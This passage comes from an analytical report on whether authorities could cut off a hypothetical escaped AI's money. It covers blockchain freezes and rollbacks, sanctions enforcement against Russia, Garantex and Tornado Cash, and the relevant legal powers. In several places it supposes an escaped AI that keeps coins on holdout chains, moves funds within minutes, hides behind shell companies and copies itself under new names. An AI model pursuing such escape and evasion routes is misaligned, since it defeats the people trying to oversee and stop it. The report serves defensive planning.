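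Requiring a legal order does not prevent mistakes either. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 wallets belonging to working businesses, including trading platforms, gambling sites and currency exchanges, because of a sealed civil case in New York. ZachXBT found no apparent connection between the firms, according to Parameter's *Circle's USDC Wallet Freeze Sparks Industry Outrage as ZachXBT Condemns Action*. One wallet was part of a bridge, a service that moves coins between blockchains. AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* blames tracing software that treats addresses using the same service as if they had the same owner, and says nobody seems to have checked the results by hand. Circle soon reversed at least one of the freezes.

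On Ethereum, Circle has reversed 27.6% of its freezes and Tether 11.3%, according to Bitquery. Circle may make more mistakes or be better at correcting them. Its policy also allows it to lift a freeze when the legal order behind it lapses, and an order can lapse without having been wrong.

Freezing addresses sooner would usually mean acting on weaker evidence. *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026) examined nearly 55 million Ethereum wallets that had used USDT or USDC and identified about 364,000 (0.7%) as malicious or suspicious. A screening program that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 327,000 suspicious wallets and 546,000 innocent ones, so more than 60% of its alarms would be false. For conventional screening, *StableAML* cites an estimate that more than 95% of alarms are false. An issuer that froze every flagged wallet immediately would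 catch more money before it moved, but most of the people it locked out would be innocent.

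## Can a blockchain take back coins it has already recorded?

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could freeze them. Two days after the Binance theft of October 2026, the thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, according to TRM Labs figures in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). When thieves keep their own keys, only the people who maintain a blockchain can take the coins back. Maintainers of smaller chains have done so several times, once on the day of the theft. Ethereum's users have done it only once, in 2016.

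### Four acts that people call rollbacks

News reports use "rollback" for four different actions. In a true rollback, validators replace all of the blockchain's history since the theft, including records of unrelated payments.

Operators can instead keep the recorded history and change a single balance by installing software with a new rule that moves particular coins to another address. This usually requires a hard fork.

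Validators can also freeze an address by leaving its transactions out of new blocks. How many validators have to agree depends on the chain's design. On Sui, a transaction needs approval from validators with about two thirds of the stake (the coins that back them), so validators with just over a third can stop it. On Ethereum, validators take turns proposing blocks, so a single validator who disagrees with the freeze can include the transaction unless the others reject that block.

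A halt stops everyone's payments. It takes nothing from the thief, but it keeps the coins in place while people decide what to do.

None of these acts can touch coins that have already moved to another chain.

### Bitcoin, August 2010

On 15 August 2010, someone used an arithmetic bug in Bitcoin's software to create more than 184 billion coins, although Bitcoin's rules allow only 21 million in total. Users noticed the block within hours, and Bitcoin's anonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, released a corrected version of the software the same day. Miners, Bitcoin's validators, installed it and began building the chain from the block before the bad one.

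Bitcoin's software follows the valid chain with the most computing work behind it. The corrected chain overtook the faulty one after about 50 blocks, in less than a day, and the 184 billion coins ceased to exist.

Bitcoin was tiny in 2010, and hardly anyone relied on a payment from that day. The new coins also broke a rule everyone already accepted, so the miners were enforcing Bitcoin's rules rather than making an exception. Litecoin's miners did something similar in April 2026, when they replaced 13 blocks that depended on a coin-creation bug. index.vn reports that the developers insisted they had not rolled back any valid history.

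Theft is harder to reverse because the thief usually has a valid signature or has found a transaction that the rules permit. Validators can therefore undo the theft only by overriding their own rules.

### Ethereum and The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. By June 2016, investors had paid in about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million when they invested. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth at least $50 million.

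The fund's rules gave everyone else time to respond. The attacker had moved the ether into a new offshoot of the fund, and nobody could withdraw money from a new offshoot for at least 27 days, so the ether stayed in one known place until then.

Developers first proposed that miners, who validated Ethereum transactions at the time, should block any that moved the money. They dropped the plan on 28 June after researchers found that anyone could swamp the miners with transactions that took a lot of computation to check but paid no fee once blocked.

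The developers then turned to a hard fork. In an online vote weighted by holdings, 87% of the votes favoured it, but holders of only about 5% of all ether took part. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most miners adopted software that moved the fund's ether, including the attacker's share, to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. The attacker lost all the stolen ether on the main chain, while all other transactions stood.

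### What the thief kept on Ethereum Classic

A minority of users opposed changing the ledger to undo a theft and kept running the old software. Their chain became Ethereum Classic. The two chains shared the same history up to the fork, so anyone who had owned ten ether now had ten coins on each. The theft was not reversed on the Classic chain, so the attacker still controlled 3.6 million coins there.

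Those coins had value because people still wanted them. The exchange Poloniex began trading them within days, and they mostly sold for between $1 and $2 over the next three months. At those prices the attacker's coins were worth about $4 million to $7 million, roughly a tenth of the value of the stolen ether. Selling them all at once would have pushed the price down, but the attacker did exchange some for bitcoin.

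The holdouts needed only enough computing power to keep the old chain running and some buyers for its coins, not a majority. If a chain splits over a rogue AI's coins, the AI will likewise keep its coins on the holdouts' version, whatever they are worth there.

Outsiders with enough computing power can also replace a small chain's history. In August 2020 an attacker did this to Ethereum Classic, replacing more than 3,000 blocks and spending about $5.6 million worth of coins twice.

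### BNB Chain, Sui and Flow

Newer chains have usually blocked addresses first. In October 2022 an attacker forged withdrawal proofs to create 2 million coins on BNB Chain, worth about $570 million. Developers and validators halted the chain, then added the attacker's address to a public blacklist in its software. The attacker got away with only about $100 million to $110 million, according to a survey by Bybit's security team, *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025).

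On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui blockchain. Around $60 million left the chain. Validators froze the other $162 million by adding the thief's two addresses to a blocklist in their software settings, which required no vote and no change to Sui's rules.

Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, then proposed code that would have let validators move the coins without the thief's signature. It withdrew the proposal within hours after users objected, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. A week later, a vote approved a software upgrade that did much the same thing. Elem and Talmon's *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports that 90.9% of the stake voted yes and that the Sui Foundation, which supports the chain, abstained. The coins went to an account that required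 four of six signatures, from which they were to be returned to users.

The validators may have had less freedom than that majority suggests. Blockworks points out that each needed a bond of 30 million SUI, then worth about $114 million, which could make it costly to ignore the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation replied that it cannot control validators or block addresses.

Flow's developers planned a true rollback and then abandoned it. In late December 2025 an attacker created counterfeit tokens on Flow and extracted about $3.9 million before validators halted the chain. The developers wanted to discard several hours of history. A co-founder of deBridge, which moves coins between chains, objected that the rollback would duplicate the balances of people who had moved coins off Flow in those hours and erase the balances of people who had moved coins onto it.

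Flow instead restricted 1,060 accounts, under 0.01% of the total, and destroyed the counterfeit tokens. Elem and Talmon note that other users kept their transactions.

### Arbitrum and KelpDAO, April 2026

Arbitrum is a "layer 2", a chain that processes its own transactions but relies on contracts on Ethereum. A 12-member Security Council can change those contracts in an emergency if nine members agree.

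On 18 April 2026, thieves believed to be North Korean took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service for people who have put up ether as validators' stakes. They moved some of the proceeds to the Arbitrum blockchain. Nine members of Arbitrum's council voted to intervene, according to index.vn, after what one of them, Griff Green, described as countless hours of debate. The council briefly changed a contract so that Arbitrum would accept an order as if the thieves had signed it. It then moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to an address that only a further governance decision can unlock, and restored the original contract. Arbitrum calls this a freeze, although the council moved the coins out of the thieves' address.

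Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the time as 11:26 p.m. Eastern Time on 21 April, which is a day late. *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), a reconstruction from blockchain records, puts the transfer at 03:35:08 UTC on 21April, which was 11:35 p.m. on 20 April in New York. The Block reported the freeze less than an hour later in *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

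The council therefore acted about 58 hours after the theft and caught roughly a quarter of the stolen funds. It could not reach coins that had stayed on Ethereum. Donors did more for the victims. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that a relief fund had secured more than $300 million by the end of April.

The council used the same method on 30 October, the day after the Binance theft. It took 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own ARB tokens, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). Together they were worth about $30 million, or under 0.5% of what the thieves had stolen. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that in December a vote on returning them to Binance reached its minimum turnout, with 160.6 million ARB in favour.

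### Cronos rewinds two hours

The clearest recent rollback took place on 30 August 2026 on Cronos, a chain backed by the exchange Crypto.com. An attacker had inflated the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed $120.4 million against it from Tectonic, the chain's largest lending service. Validators halted the chain and discarded 10,961 blocks, or an hour and 54 minutes of history, according to *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit* (Daodu, 2026).

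The chain restarted from the earlier block at 23:49 UTC that day, according to Cronos Network (2026). The rollback reversed about $111.2 million. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports that $9.19 million had already left the chain, which is about 7.6% of the two amounts combined. Bitquery (2026) puts the loss at $8.3 million and found that the last transfer out cleared 83 seconds before the halt.

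The rollback also erased every unrelated payment made in those two hours. Someone who had sold a token and sent the proceeds to another chain could have ended up with both the token and the money, and someone who had shipped goods could have lost the payment. Companies that keep copies of the ledger had to repair them. Tatum, one such company, replayed its records from the last surviving block.

### Why Ethereum did not reverse the Bybit theft

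On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers took about 401,000 ether and related tokens, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. Some well-known traders called for a rollback. Ethereum's developers refused, and Tim Beiko, who coordinates work on its core software, explained why the 2016 remedy was no longer suitable.

The DAO's ether had been stuck in one place for a month, whereas the Bybit thieves began moving the ether they stole immediately. A rule that changed selected balances would have had to cover a growing number of addresses, some of which soon belonged to people who had bought the coins in good faith.

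Rewinding the whole chain would have recovered the coins still on Ethereum, but other users would have lost money. Suppose a thief sells 100 ether to a trader for bitcoin, and Ethereum's validators then rewind to before the theft. The ether returns to the victim, but Bitcoin's ledger has not changed, so the thief keeps the bitcoin and the trader has neither the ether nor the bitcoin. The trader now bears the loss, like the Germans who sold pianos for Reichsmarks in June 1948.

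When a chain replaces recorded blocks, its records may no longer match those of services that have already acted on them. Two accidents show this on a small scale. When Litecoin's miners displaced the 13 bad blocks, THORChain, a service that swaps coins between chains, had already paid out bitcoin for 10 litecoin, according to index.vn. On 31 October 2026, Ethereum briefly replaced a few recent blocks, as sometimes happens when validators' computers disagree about the latest one. THORChain then refunded a deposit of 10 ether twice and suspended most of its swaps, as 品傳媒's *以太坊區塊重組意外卡住THORChain 幣安駭款洗錢路徑暫時受阻* (2026) reports. A deliberate rewind of a day or more would cause such mismatches across thousands of services.

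Stablecoins add another difficulty. If Ethereum split in two, every USDC would exist on both chains, but Circle, which issues USDC, would have only one dollar in reserve for each pair. Circle would have to choose which chain's coins to honour, and so would Tether. Most lenders and exchanges would probably have to follow them, so a few companies could largely decide which chain survived.

Bybit recovered very little. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported in April 2025 that 3.8% of the stolen money was frozen, 27.6% could no longer be traced, and 68.6% was still traceable. Being able to trace the money did not return it to Bybit, and by then the thieves had exchanged most of the ether for bitcoin.

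Binance has done much better, having recovered or frozen about $2.86 billion, or 45% of its loss, by 1 December 2026, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). But most of that came from stablecoin issuers, and the total has not grown since the day after the theft.

| Case | What the operators did | Time from theft or error | Caught | Got away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
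| Bitcoin, 2010 | Replaced history | Under a day | 184 billion false coins | Nothing |
| Ethereum, 2016 | Changed balances | 33 days | 3.6 million ether | The same number of Classic coins |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Halted, then blocked an address | Hours | About $460 million | $100–110 million |
| Sui, 2025 | Blocked two addresses, then changed balances | Hours, then about a week | $162 million | About $60 million |
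| Flow, 2025 | Halted, then restricted accounts | Hours | The remaining counterfeit tokens | $3.9 million |
| Arbitrum, 2026 (KelpDAO) | Changed one balance | 58 hours | $71 million | About $220 million |
| Cronos, 2026 | Halted, then replaced history | About 2 hours, then later the same day | $111.2 million | $9.19 million |

### How quickly different authorities act

These are the famous cases, and people are more likely to remember a successful rescue. Elem and Talmon studied a wider set of 705 incidents between 2016 and 2026. They judged that some emergency power could in principle have helped in 601 of them, and found that somebody had used such a power in 130 of those. Those 130 cases were 22% of the 601 but accounted for 78% of the money lost, so people seem to intervene mainly in the largest thefts.

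For 52 cases with reliable timings, they compared three kinds of authority:

| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average share contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group with the keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or community-wide decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The last group has only five cases, including the DAO fork and the Sui vote. In several of them, the coins could not move while people deliberated, because validators had already blocked them or, in The DAO's case, because of the waiting period. These cases therefore don't show that slow votes work best. Elem and Talmon treat the 87.8% as a measure of recovery, not of stopping a theft in progress.

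The times also start from the first credible alert, so they exclude the time before anyone notices a problem. In 2022, the theft of about $625 million from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days. Many of the 52 cases involve pausing a single application or freezing a token, so they are only an indirect guide to how quickly validators would act.

Even 30 minutes can be too slow. After the Binance theft, about 150 addresses on Tron usually passed the stolen money on within two minutes of receiving it, according to 品傳媒's summary of an analysis by the tracing firm Elliptic. Elliptic thought the transfers were almost certainly automated, and an AI could presumably move money as quickly.

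Elem and Talmon also offer a formula for choosing who should have the power to intervene. In simplified form it is

expected cost = standing cost + chance of attack × (minutes to contain × loss per minute + disruption).

A chain loses trust when someone has the power to intervene, even if they never use it. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given year is 10%, a theft drains $500,000 a minute, and any intervention costs bystanders $5 million. A small group that needs 30 minutes to act has an expected loss of 0.1 × ($15 million + $5 million) = $2 million a year. For a council that needs 75 minutes, the expected loss is $4.25 million. The small group is the better choice unless its power costs the chain over $2.25 million a year more in lost trust than the council's would.

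The researchers acknowledge that nobody can measure that loss of trust well. Their formula also assumes that losses grow steadily, but Tectonic's attacker borrowed the whole $120.4 million in one transaction. After that, the speed of the response affected only how much left the chain.

Narrow interventions seem to catch at least as much money as broad ones. Actions against particular accounts or features contained 43.5% of the money on average, compared with 40.4% for actions against whole applications or chains. But a narrow freeze has to cover every way of moving the coins. When the operators of the Sonic chain froze a thief's addresses in November 2025, they blocked only direct transfers, and 78.5% of the money still got away.

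### How many chains can freeze an address

After the Sui freeze, Bybit's security team surveyed 166 chains for the power to freeze addresses, because few chains disclose it in their documentation. The team used an AI system to search each chain's code, then checked the results by hand. Sixteen chains could already freeze addresses, and another 19 could do so after fairly small changes. Together they make up 21% of the sample.

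Five of the 16 blockchains keep a public blacklist in the software itself. Ten, including Sui, use private settings files that only validators and core developers can see. The last, HECO, keeps its list in a smart contract, so an administrator can add an address with immediate effect.

VeChain objected to being counted among the 16. It blacklisted 469 addresses after a theft of about $6.6 million in 2019, but says that validators enforce the list under a community vote and that no single administrator controls it. Who controls the list matters to users who fear abuse, but a thief loses access to the coins either way.

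The survey gives only a rough idea of how much wealth validators could reach. It counts chains regardless of size, and neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum is among the 35. A chain may also add a freezing feature when it needs one. Aptos did so within weeks of the Sui freeze, and Arbitrum was on the list of 19 when its council acted for KelpDAO. Cronos is on neither list, since validators can discard blocks without such a feature.

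### The dispute over immutability

Many people value blockchains because nobody is supposed to be able to change a recorded transaction, a property known as immutability. Supporters of the KelpDAO freeze thought this was a poor reason to let a nuclear-armed state keep stolen money. *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* quotes several people, including the investor Haseeb Qureshi, who said, "Decentralization is not a suicide pact" (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026). The council had affected no other users and could not spend the ether without a further vote.

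Critics worried that the council would use its power against other people. Michael Egorov, founder of the trading service Curve, argued that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". A government that has seen the council act against North Korea could order it to act against a dissident, and the council could no longer reply that this was impossible. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro thought such freezes called into question the purpose of finance without middlemen.

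So far, the critics' fear has not come true on Arbitrum. Its council has publicly used the method against two large thefts, both attributed to North Korea. But two cases in six months are little evidence, and the second revived complaints about the council's power, according to Brooks (2026) in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*.

Blockchains are less immutable in practice than many users believe. In *Defining DLT Immutability*, Lynham and Goodell (2025) surveyed people who run validators in Cosmos, a family of linked blockchains, and interviewed seven of them at length. At least half of the survey respondents thought that blockchains should be immutable. Yet several interviewees had knowingly run software that changed an account's balance, usually because a vote had approved it. Some never checked the code in an upgrade, and one thought that objecting would make no difference.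 Seven interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that many operators would run software that changes a balance if a vote that looked legitimate had approved it.

Capozzalo and Russo's newsletter proposes a compromise. Some chains would have no council, while others would publish strict conditions for intervening and automatically reverse any intervention that a vote did not approve within a fixed time. Users could then choose which risk to accept, but thieves would have good reason to choose a chain without a council.

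Published conditions would also have to cover a rogue AI. Capozzalo and Russo suggest conditions that would cover money traceable to parties under sanctions, such as North Korea's hackers. A rogue AI might not be on any sanctions list, and it might not have stolen its coins.

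## Who has to cooperate, and what makes them do it?

A bank that refuses a customer loses the fees, and another bank may collect them instead. States and validators are similarly tempted to keep serving the target. Each will join a refusal only if it expects to lose more than it gains by serving the target.

### Why the last holdout earns the most

Suppose a rogue AI pays $10 million a year in bank fees and splits its business evenly among whichever of ten banks will accept it. As long as at least one bank serves it, its fraud also costs each of the ten banks $3 million a year.

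If all ten banks serve the AI, each collects $1 million in fees, loses $3 million to fraud and ends up $2 million worse off. If all ten refuse, nobody loses anything. But a bank that expects the other nine to refuse can collect the whole $10 million and come out $7 million ahead. A bank that expects the others to serve the AI also does better by joining them, because it will lose $3 million to fraud either way. All ten therefore serve it, although they would all be better off if none did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to serve the AI grows as more banks refuse, because the same fees are split among fewer banks.

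Suppose the United States threatens to cut off dollar access for any bank that serves the AI, and a bank that serves it anyway has a 10% chance of getting caught.

| | Large international bank | Small border bank |
|---|---|---|
| Gain as the only holdout | $7 million | $7 million |
| Value of its dollar business | $200 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss at a 10% risk | $20 million | $0.5 million |
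| Better choice | Refuse | Serve |

The threat deters the large bank but not the small one, which would gain $7 million and lose $5 million even if punishment were certain. To deter the small bank, governments would have to threaten something it values more, such as its licence.

Even without any threat, sellers may refuse money because they doubt they can pass it on. Suppose it costs a server company $90 to supply the AI, and the AI offers coins worth $100. If the coins become worthless when the next person refuses them, the company should accept only if it is more than 90% sure that the next person will take them. Each refusal makes others more likely, whereas with fees the opposite happens. The AI could win back some sellers by offering coins worth $150, since they would then need to be only 60% sure, but its money would buy a third less.

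Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people can still recognise the money after it has changed hands. In 2024 many Chinese banks began treating all yuan that had passed through Russia's financial system as "tainted", according to Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński's *Russia’s weak spot*. A public blockchain makes tainted money easy to identify, because anyone can see a coin's past transactions.

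### The American threat to foreign banks

Most countries never joined the sanctions on Russia, and their companies took over much of the trade that Western firms gave up. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found that Russia's direct imports of sanctioned goods fell by 55%, but its total imports of those goods fell by only 27% through 2023.

On 22 December 2023, President Joe Biden authorised the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled significant payments for Russia's military suppliers. Such penalties on third parties are called secondary sanctions. A bank could be liable whether it acted "knowingly or unknowingly", as Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains, so it could not protect itself by checking its customers' payments less closely.

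The large banks reacted like the large bank in the table. Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo said in an interview that their executives soon asked for meetings about keeping access to the dollar, because the banks' Russian business was much smaller than their dollar business (Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*). Wiśniewska (2025), in *A game of cat and mouse*, adds that banks are easier to pressure than other companies, because relatively few of them handle international payments and they already have to check their customers.

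Payments slowed within weeks. Russian oil companies waited up to several months for money from banks in China, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Recorder's *Russia struggles to collect oil payments*. Kasyanchuk's *Secondary sanctions & Russia's falling imports* calculates from customs data that Russia's imports from several of its largest trading partners fell by about a third in the first quarter of 2024. China's exports to Russia had been growing, but in March they were 14% lower than a year earlier.

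Over a longer period the effect looks smaller. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński found that Türkiye's exports to Russia fell by about 20% in the first seven months of 2024, while China's hardly changed and by August were 10% higher than a year before. They give no trade total for the UAE, but report that in late August banks there were rejecting payments for Chinese electronics if the final customer was Russian. Russia's total imports fell by about 8% in eight months, from $203 billion to $187 billion. The threat probably did not cause all of that fall, since Russia's central bank also blamed high interest rates and a weak rouble.

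Small banks near the Chinese border, with few links to the global financial system, took on some of the payments that the large banks refused. They lacked the staff and resources to handle the same volume. Russian importers could still pay for most goods, but they paid more and waited longer.

Banks also refused payments that no sanctions prohibited. The economist Elina Rybakova told Kasyanchuk that frightened banks retreat "a full half a kilometer" from the red line. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński report that importers of clothing and cars had some of the worst difficulties. If banks faced a similar threat over a rogue AI, they might turn away ordinary companies that let AI agents make payments.

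The United States achieved all this without carrying out the threat. Hilgenstock (2025) writes in *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* that the country had taken no enforcement action under the order in almost two years. Makarin and Nigmatulina estimate that the risk of further sanctions alone reduced Russia's imports over 2022 and 2023 by about a month and a half's worth, including imports of goods that were never sanctioned.

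A threat works less well if everyone knows that carrying it out would hurt the country making it. Deccan Herald's *Why haven’t sanctions stopped Russia* points out that punishing a major Chinese bank could stop American companies from paying their Chinese suppliers. The United States has mostly punished smaller foreign targets, and more of them each year. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* reports that the share of U.S. Russia sanctions listings naming people and companies outside Russia rose from about 5% in 2022 to 33% in 2025.

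A state can order its companies to ignore foreign sanctions, but the European Union has tried this with little success. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, European companies abandoned their Iranian business anyway, because they could not risk losing access to the dollar. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate payment channel for trade with Iran in 2019, and its owners closed it in 2023. Hilgenstock, who works for the Kyiv School of Economics, wants the EU to adopt secondary sanctions of its own. Since July 2025 the EU has been able to ban dealings with foreign banks and cryptocurrency firms that seriously undermine its Russia sanctions.

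If an AI kept its money in dollars or in banks that need dollars, the US government alone could do a great deal to discipline holdouts. It would have much less influence over a bank that needed no dollars, or over a state that hoped to profit from the AI or control it.

### Garantex and its successors

Garantex was a Moscow-based cryptocurrency exchange popular with criminals and with Russians under sanctions. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, but it stayed open for almost three more years. It processed at least $96 billion from 2019 until the authorities shut it down, according to Willkie's *DOJ announces the seizure of domains associated with cryptocurrency exchange Garantex* (2025).

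On 6 March 2025, Tether froze about $28 million in USDT at Garantex, and the exchange announced that it was suspending its services, according to TRM Labs' *Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand*. American, German and Finnish authorities took over its web addresses the same day. Its customers had traded about $14.5 billion in 2024, according to Global Ledger's *Same Garantex different sauce. New Russian exchange Grinex launched*. That is about $40 million a day, so the frozen USDT equaled roughly 17 hours of trading.

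A successor called Grinex opened four days later. Its owners seem to have prepared for a shutdown, since Crystal Intelligence found that they had registered its web address in 2024. In January, Garantex had begun moving funds into A7A5, a new rouble stablecoin that neither Tether nor Circle could freeze. Global Ledger reports that some customers got their balances back at Grinex, though nobody has established what share of the frozen value they recovered. Two rival exchanges gained business that March. All three tracing firms sell their services to investigators, but their accounts agree on the main points, and the US Treasury later reached the same conclusion about Grinex.

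The United States sanctioned Grinex on 14 August 2025, more than five months after the exchange opened. Britain followed on 20 August, according to Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025). The six-day gap was short for two governments, but it gave customers who saw the American announcement time to move any assets that only British firms could freeze.

Pressure on banks had meanwhile helped the new coin, A7A5. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes private stablecoins such as A7A5 as Russia's more immediate tool for payments abroad, because the United States might punish Chinese banks. More than $100 billion passed through A7A5 in its first year. By July 2026 its average daily volume had fallen 96% from its peak a year earlier, according to an analysis by the tracing firm Elliptic that the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал (2026) summarises. American, British and EU sanctions contributed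 to the fall, as did Russia's central bank, which had tightened control over card payments, the easiest way for ordinary Russians to buy the coin.

The company behind A7A5 kept operating. On 1 October 2026, the US Treasury alleged that agents of the payment network A7 had processed more than $17 billion in 18 months, some of it for Iran (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Blacklists Russia’s A7 Payment Platform Over Alleged Sanctions Evasion*, 2026). A7 denies working with Iran and says it serves legitimate trade. According to Meduza, the Treasury can now bar American banks from any transfer involving A7's foreign shell companies.

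If authorities list one company at a time, anyone who can open a new company can stay ahead of them. In 2025 the U.S. Treasury cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian payments company. The Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* describes a plan to extend that ban to "any successor entity", which would partly solve the problem. Banks would no longer have to wait for a new listing, but they would have to judge for themselves who counts as a successor. An AI that can copy itself and open accounts under new names would make that judgement much harder.

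### Tornado Cash, a target nobody owned

Unlike Garantex, which had managers, offices and web addresses, Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum and other blockchains. It pools many users' coins so that outsiders cannot easily tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change or switch off the main programs, which have run since then without needing anyone's permission. This makes Tornado Cash the closest existing parallel to a rogue AI.

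On 8 August 2022, OFAC, the US sanctions office, blacklisted Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Most businesses around it complied quickly. Circle froze about $75,000 in USDC held in its contracts, the code-hosting site GitHub removed the project, and companies that connect people's wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to it. Tether did not comply until the end of 2023.

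Ethereum's validators were divided. On one day in November 2022, operators with a policy of leaving out blacklisted addresses produced nearly 80% of new blocks. Even that hardly slowed the service down. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if a share *c* of blocks leave a transaction out,

average wait = 12 seconds ÷ (1 − *c*).

With 79% of the network refusing a payment, the average wait is 57 seconds instead of 12. The delay is short because any willing validator can include the payment and collect the fee. By the following February, the share refusing had fallen below half.

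But most users left. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, counted every deposit and withdrawal on three blockchains. Before the listing, people made more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum alone. Within a month, transactions on all three chains had fallen by more than 90%. Fear of prosecution was probably the main reason. The departures then made the service less useful to those who remained, because a smaller pool hides each deposit less well.

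The 90% figure is for the number of transactions rather than their value, but the Ethereum pools also lost more than two thirds of their holdings within 18 months. The study leaves out copies of the programs that other people run, so total use of such tools may have fallen by less. Some of the worst offenders also kept using Tornado Cash, because thieves already under sanctions had little to fear from using a blacklisted service. UN sanctions monitors reported that North Korean hackers put $147.5 million through it in March 2024.

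In *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem*, Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024) followed 43 people and companies whose bitcoin addresses OFAC had listed. About half stopped using those addresses. The rest kept moving money through them, which a listing cannot prevent when the owner keeps the keys.

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury with funding from the exchange Coinbase. In November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and nobody can own a program that nobody can alter or stop others from using. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the blacklist on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found no rise in weekly transactions over the next three months, so the lost users had not come back.

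Prosecutors could still charge the people who built Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of the developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

### Which legal powers could reach an AI?

The appeals court was interpreting the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. Under IEEPA the president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

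An AI could fail both tests. Suppose a Californian company's model escapes, runs on American servers and earns money from American customers. The threat began in the United States, and no foreigner has an obvious claim to the money. If the AI holds its savings through a foreign company or pays a helper abroad, the government has a much better case, because OFAC interprets "interest" very broadly.

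The Tornado Cash ruling would not automatically protect an AI's savings, because it concerned the programs themselves, whereas people can own bitcoin. But the law does not recognise an AI as an owner. Money it holds might belong to its developer, to the people it defrauded, to someone who signed for a bank account, or to nobody, and each possibility could require a different legal procedure.

OFAC's rules on companies have a related gap. A company is automatically blocked if people on the blacklist own at least half of it. The rule ignores control, so a company that takes all its instructions from an AI would escape it if the shareholder on paper were innocent. OFAC could list that company by name once somebody had identified it.

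Other American powers depend less on who the owner is. In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues the property itself, and the court can proceed even if no owner appears. But the government must connect the property to a crime, which would be difficult if the AI had earned its money through honest work. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which the Treasury used against Huione, also lets the Treasury restrict an entire class of transactions involving a foreign country. The Treasury could define that class by a pattern of payments, without naming a person, though it would again need a foreign connection.

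The GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law, suits an AI case quite well because an order to freeze stablecoins doesn't have to name an owner. The order must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. If a foreign issuer ignores such orders, the Treasury can stop American platforms from trading its coins. But a court or agency still needs another law that authorizes it to issue the order.

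Only the UN Security Council can require every member state to freeze the same assets, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects states to carry out the UN's terrorism and weapons freezes "without delay", ideally within hours. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks warier of them. The UN lists cover particular individuals and groups under particular resolutions, so the Council would probably have to pass a new resolution for a rogue AI and decide how to describe a target that has no birth date or passport and may exist in thousands of copies.

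Since 2023, the FATF has also asked states to give their authorities the power to suspend suspicious transactions quickly. Authorities could use this power in the first hours of an emergency to gain a few days, since they need only suspect a crime and do not have to wait for anyone to add a name to a list.

### What has to be ready beforehand

Officials could not settle these questions during the emergency. The AI could spend its money while they argued, and a bank that acted without clear authority might face a lawsuit.

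The cooperating parties would first need to agree on what triggers repudiation. One possibility is a developer's confirmation that a copy of its model is running outside its control and holds money. Requiring proof of serious harm would delay action until it was too late to do much good, while acting on any unexplained payment by an AI agent would affect ordinary businesses. Developers might also hesitate to report an escape because they could be sued for damages, so a duty to report would need penalties for failing to do so.

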